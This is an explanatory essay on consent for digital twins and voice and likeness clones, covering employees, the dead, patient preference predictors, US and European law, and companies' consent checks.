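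Many twins are inaccurate, which limits what they can reveal about anyone. But an inaccurate twin may also attribute an opinion to a participant who doesn't hold it, and the participant may never find out.

### Employees and their replacements

An employer who trains a model on a worker's calls, emails or code usually wants the job done and has little interest in reproducing the worker. If 500 people in a call centre supply the data, one person's refusal barely affects the model, just as having one fewer training participant barely affected Park and colleagues' classifier. Individual consent therefore gives most workers little bargaining power. A union that can withhold all 500 people's data has much more. A radio presenter has more individual bargaining power than most workers because the station needs that particular voice.

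California's AB 2602 and a similar New York law, both in force since January 2025, cover contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Both laws apply only to replicas of a voice or likeness, so they don't protect a claims adjuster whose written decisions are used to train a replacement model.

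Data protection regulators in the European Union generally doubt that employees can consent freely to what their employer does with their data, because employees who refuse may fear the consequences. Employers usually rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate business interest. Workers may then have a right to be informed and a right to object, but an objection does not always stop the employer.

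### The dead

In *Digital Cloning of the Dead*, Iwasaki (2023) asked 222 American adults about a company that recreates a dead woman for her family and friends. About 58% found this acceptable if she had agreed to it while alive, and about 3% if she had objected. The sample was small and the case was hypothetical, but the large gap suggests that people care a great deal about what the dead person wanted. Most people leave no instructions, so Iwasaki favours a default rule against cloning them.

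Another weakness of a model of a dead person is that nobody can check its answers against the person's own. If a man asks a model of his grandmother what she would think of his marriage, the reply will combine her letters with the model's general idea of women like her. He cannot tell how much came from each.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Rid and Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the preferences of people with similar characteristics.

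*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own data, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. If the patient later lost the capacity to decide, relatives and doctors would describe the situation to the model and treat its answer as evidence of what the patient would want. The paper argues that such a model is feasible and desirable but doesn't test one.

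In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Sharadin (2018) objects to the original predictor on the grounds that a statistical prediction is the wrong kind of reason for treating someone in a particular way. The fact that most similar patients would refuse a ventilator doesn't show that this patient would. Using personal data partly answers the objection, since the model can draw on the patient's own words. But digital twins tend to fall back on demographics when they lack relevant information, and the family can't tell from a fluent answer that this has happened.

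The data may also have little to do with the decision. Few people have written about whether they would accept a feeding tube, and hundreds of answers on other subjects barely helped the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' new studies. Some people's wishes also change once they are ill, and a model built from their old emails can't reflect that change.

High average accuracy wouldn't be enough either. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse long-term ventilation and 20 would want it. A model that always answers "refuse" is right 80% of the time, better than the surrogates' average of 68%, but wrong about all 20 patients who would want ventilation. A model that correctly predicts 65 of the refusals and 10 of the patients who would want ventilation is right only 75% of the time, but it is the only one of the two that is right about anyone in the minority.

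Researchers could test the proposal directly by asking healthy people and their relatives the same treatment questions, having the model predict the answers, and repeating the questions a year later to see how stable the answers are. Consent is also simpler here than it looks, because people can decide while they are well whether they want such a model, which of their messages it may read, and whether it may ever outweigh their family. Wendler and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than a thousand American hospital patients and found that most supported using the original kind of predictor, though this is weaker evidence of support for a version that reads private emails.

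### Voice and likeness law in the United States

American protection still depends mainly on the state. The table also includes the main federal proposal and Denmark's bill for comparison.

| Law or bill | Status | What it protects | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Anyone's voice and likeness, including a simulated voice | 10 years, longer while in commercial use |
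| California, AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Dead people whose voice or likeness had commercial value | 70 years |
| New York, Civil Rights Law 50-f | In force since 2021 | Dead performers, against digital replicas | 40 years |
| NO FAKES bill | Not law | Anyone's voice and visual likeness | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Danish bill | Introduced October 2026 | Realistic imitations of anyone's appearance and voice | 50 years in an earlier draft |

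Tennessee's law also lets people sue distributors of software made mainly to copy a particular person without permission. The California and New York laws on the dead mostly protect people who were famous or performed for a living, so they wouldn't cover the grandmother.

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right covering any "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If passed, it would override future state laws on digital replicas but keep existing ones, S&P Global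 reports.

The version introduced in May, which the committee later amended, handles the four kinds of permission unevenly. It doesn't regulate the collection of recordings. It leaves most cloning tools alone, restricting only those whose makers design or market them mainly to copy specific people without permission. Its rules on use are the most detailed. A licence from a living adult must be in writing, give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18. Replicas already in a recording or film can stay in use on the licensed terms after the licence ends.

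The May version also gives heirs control of the right for ten years after a person's death, but oddly lets them renew it only if they show that they have made or authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. A family could keep control for seventy years by selling advertisements that use a dead relative's likeness, but would lose it after ten if it wanted to leave the relative in peace.

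### European law

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent, and she hopes it will take effect at the New Year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). The bill follows a political agreement from June 2025 (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026). An earlier draft, due to take effect in July 2026, would have protected "personal, physical characteristics" against imitations made available to the public, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. People could still have made a clone and kept it to themselves under that draft.

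The draft relied on the EU's Digital Services Act for enforcement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that making unauthorised imitations illegal would give people a legal basis to report them to platforms and have them removed. This would probably help most victims more than a right to sue an anonymous uploader.

Cyprus's parliament acted sooner, adding a similar right to its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out a drawback of using copyright law in the Danish case. Voice and image have traditionally been protected by personality rights, whereas people can potentially transfer and sell intellectual property. Someone short of money could then sign away the rights to a voice they will need for the rest of their life.

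Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. The Act does not require the subject's consent, so a clearly labelled clone would satisfy this rule even if its subject never approved it. The definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video. A separate duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but publishers are exempt if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

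The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more of the process, from collection to deletion. It applies to any information about an identifiable living person and requires a legal basis, such as consent, for each purpose the information is used for. People can withdraw consent and often demand that their data be erased, though research has exemptions. The European Data Protection Board stated in a December 2024 opinion that a model designed to reproduce personal data it was trained on, such as one fine-tuned to mimic an individual's voice, can't count as anonymous. But the GDPR doesn't protect the dead, and it exempts purely personal activities, which might include building a private chatbot from an ex-partner's messages.

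### Prose style and predicted opinions

None of the likeness laws above protects a way of writing. Copyright protects particular sentences but not the style they are written in. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas but advised against extending the law to artistic style.

A good argument against giving writers a right over their style is that it would apply to people as well as machines. The 28 writers whom Chakrabarty and colleagues paid to imitate famous authors would have needed permission for every passage. New writers learn partly by imitation, and courts would struggle to decide who owns a feature such as short sentences. The argument for some protection is that a human imitator takes time and charges for it, whereas a fine-tuned model could flood the market with imitations of an author for very little money. A narrower rule could address this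 by restricting the copying of books for training, or the sale of imitations under the author's name, without giving anyone ownership of a style.

Predicted opinions have even less protection under likeness law. A twin that answers a questionnaire has no voice or face, so the NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft wouldn't cover it. The GDPR would probably cover such a prediction if it concerned an identifiable person, and it treats information that reveals political opinions as especially sensitive. In the United States, a company that published a named woman's predicted vote might face claims under privacy or defamation law, but the state laws described above wouldn't require it to ask her first.

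### How companies check consent

Voice-cloning companies' consent checks range from a tick box to a spoken statement. Consumer Reports (2025) tested six companies for *AI Voice Cloning: Do These 6 Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Four (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let the testers clone a voice from publicly available audio after only confirming that they had the right to. Descript and Resemble AI had added steps that made this harder. Some companies may have changed their procedures since.

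In the stronger method, the speaker reads out a statement and the service compares that recording with the audio for the clone. This stops careless users, but a determined one could make a first clone with a service that has no checks and have it read the statement. That clone would probably pass the voice comparison, and asking for a random phrase doesn't help much because a clone can read any text. Users of open-source models don't have to pass any check. Consent checks can therefore reduce casual misuse, but they can't guarantee that the person cloned agreed to it.

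### The case for permissive rules

Strict consent checks would exclude some of the people who benefit most from voice cloning. Someone who has lost their speech to illness can't read out a consent statement, although old recordings may be enough to restore something like their voice. A company could instead accept a signed request and another proof of identity.

Parody has to be allowed without the subject's permission, because few politicians would agree to be mocked. The NO FAKES bill exempts satire, parody, commentary, news and scholarship. The Danish draft exempted satire and social criticism unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to the European Commission (2026). Stampe, who has seen a photograph of herself turned into a video of her speaking, admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants the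 courts to decide, B.T. reports.

Platforms will usually decide whether a replica stays up before any court does. Under the U.S. Senate's May text, a platform avoids liability by removing a reported replica as soon as feasible, and many will find that safer than judging whether a joke is legitimate. The bill lets people contest removals, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, but a parody of an election candidate is of little use if it is restored only after the vote.

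People who build detectors of cloned voices need a steady supply of clones from the newest systems, and most can use the voices of volunteers. Requiring volunteers to consent again for each new cloning system would slow this research without protecting them much, provided the clips stay within the research group.

Consent seems simplest when people build twins of themselves, since the builder is also the subject. Someone might want a model that drafts messages in their style or answers routine questions while they sleep. But a private archive like the one a volunteer supplied to Guo and colleagues also contains what friends wrote in confidence, and a model trained on it could repeat what they said. The friends might also want to know whether they are talking to the twin.
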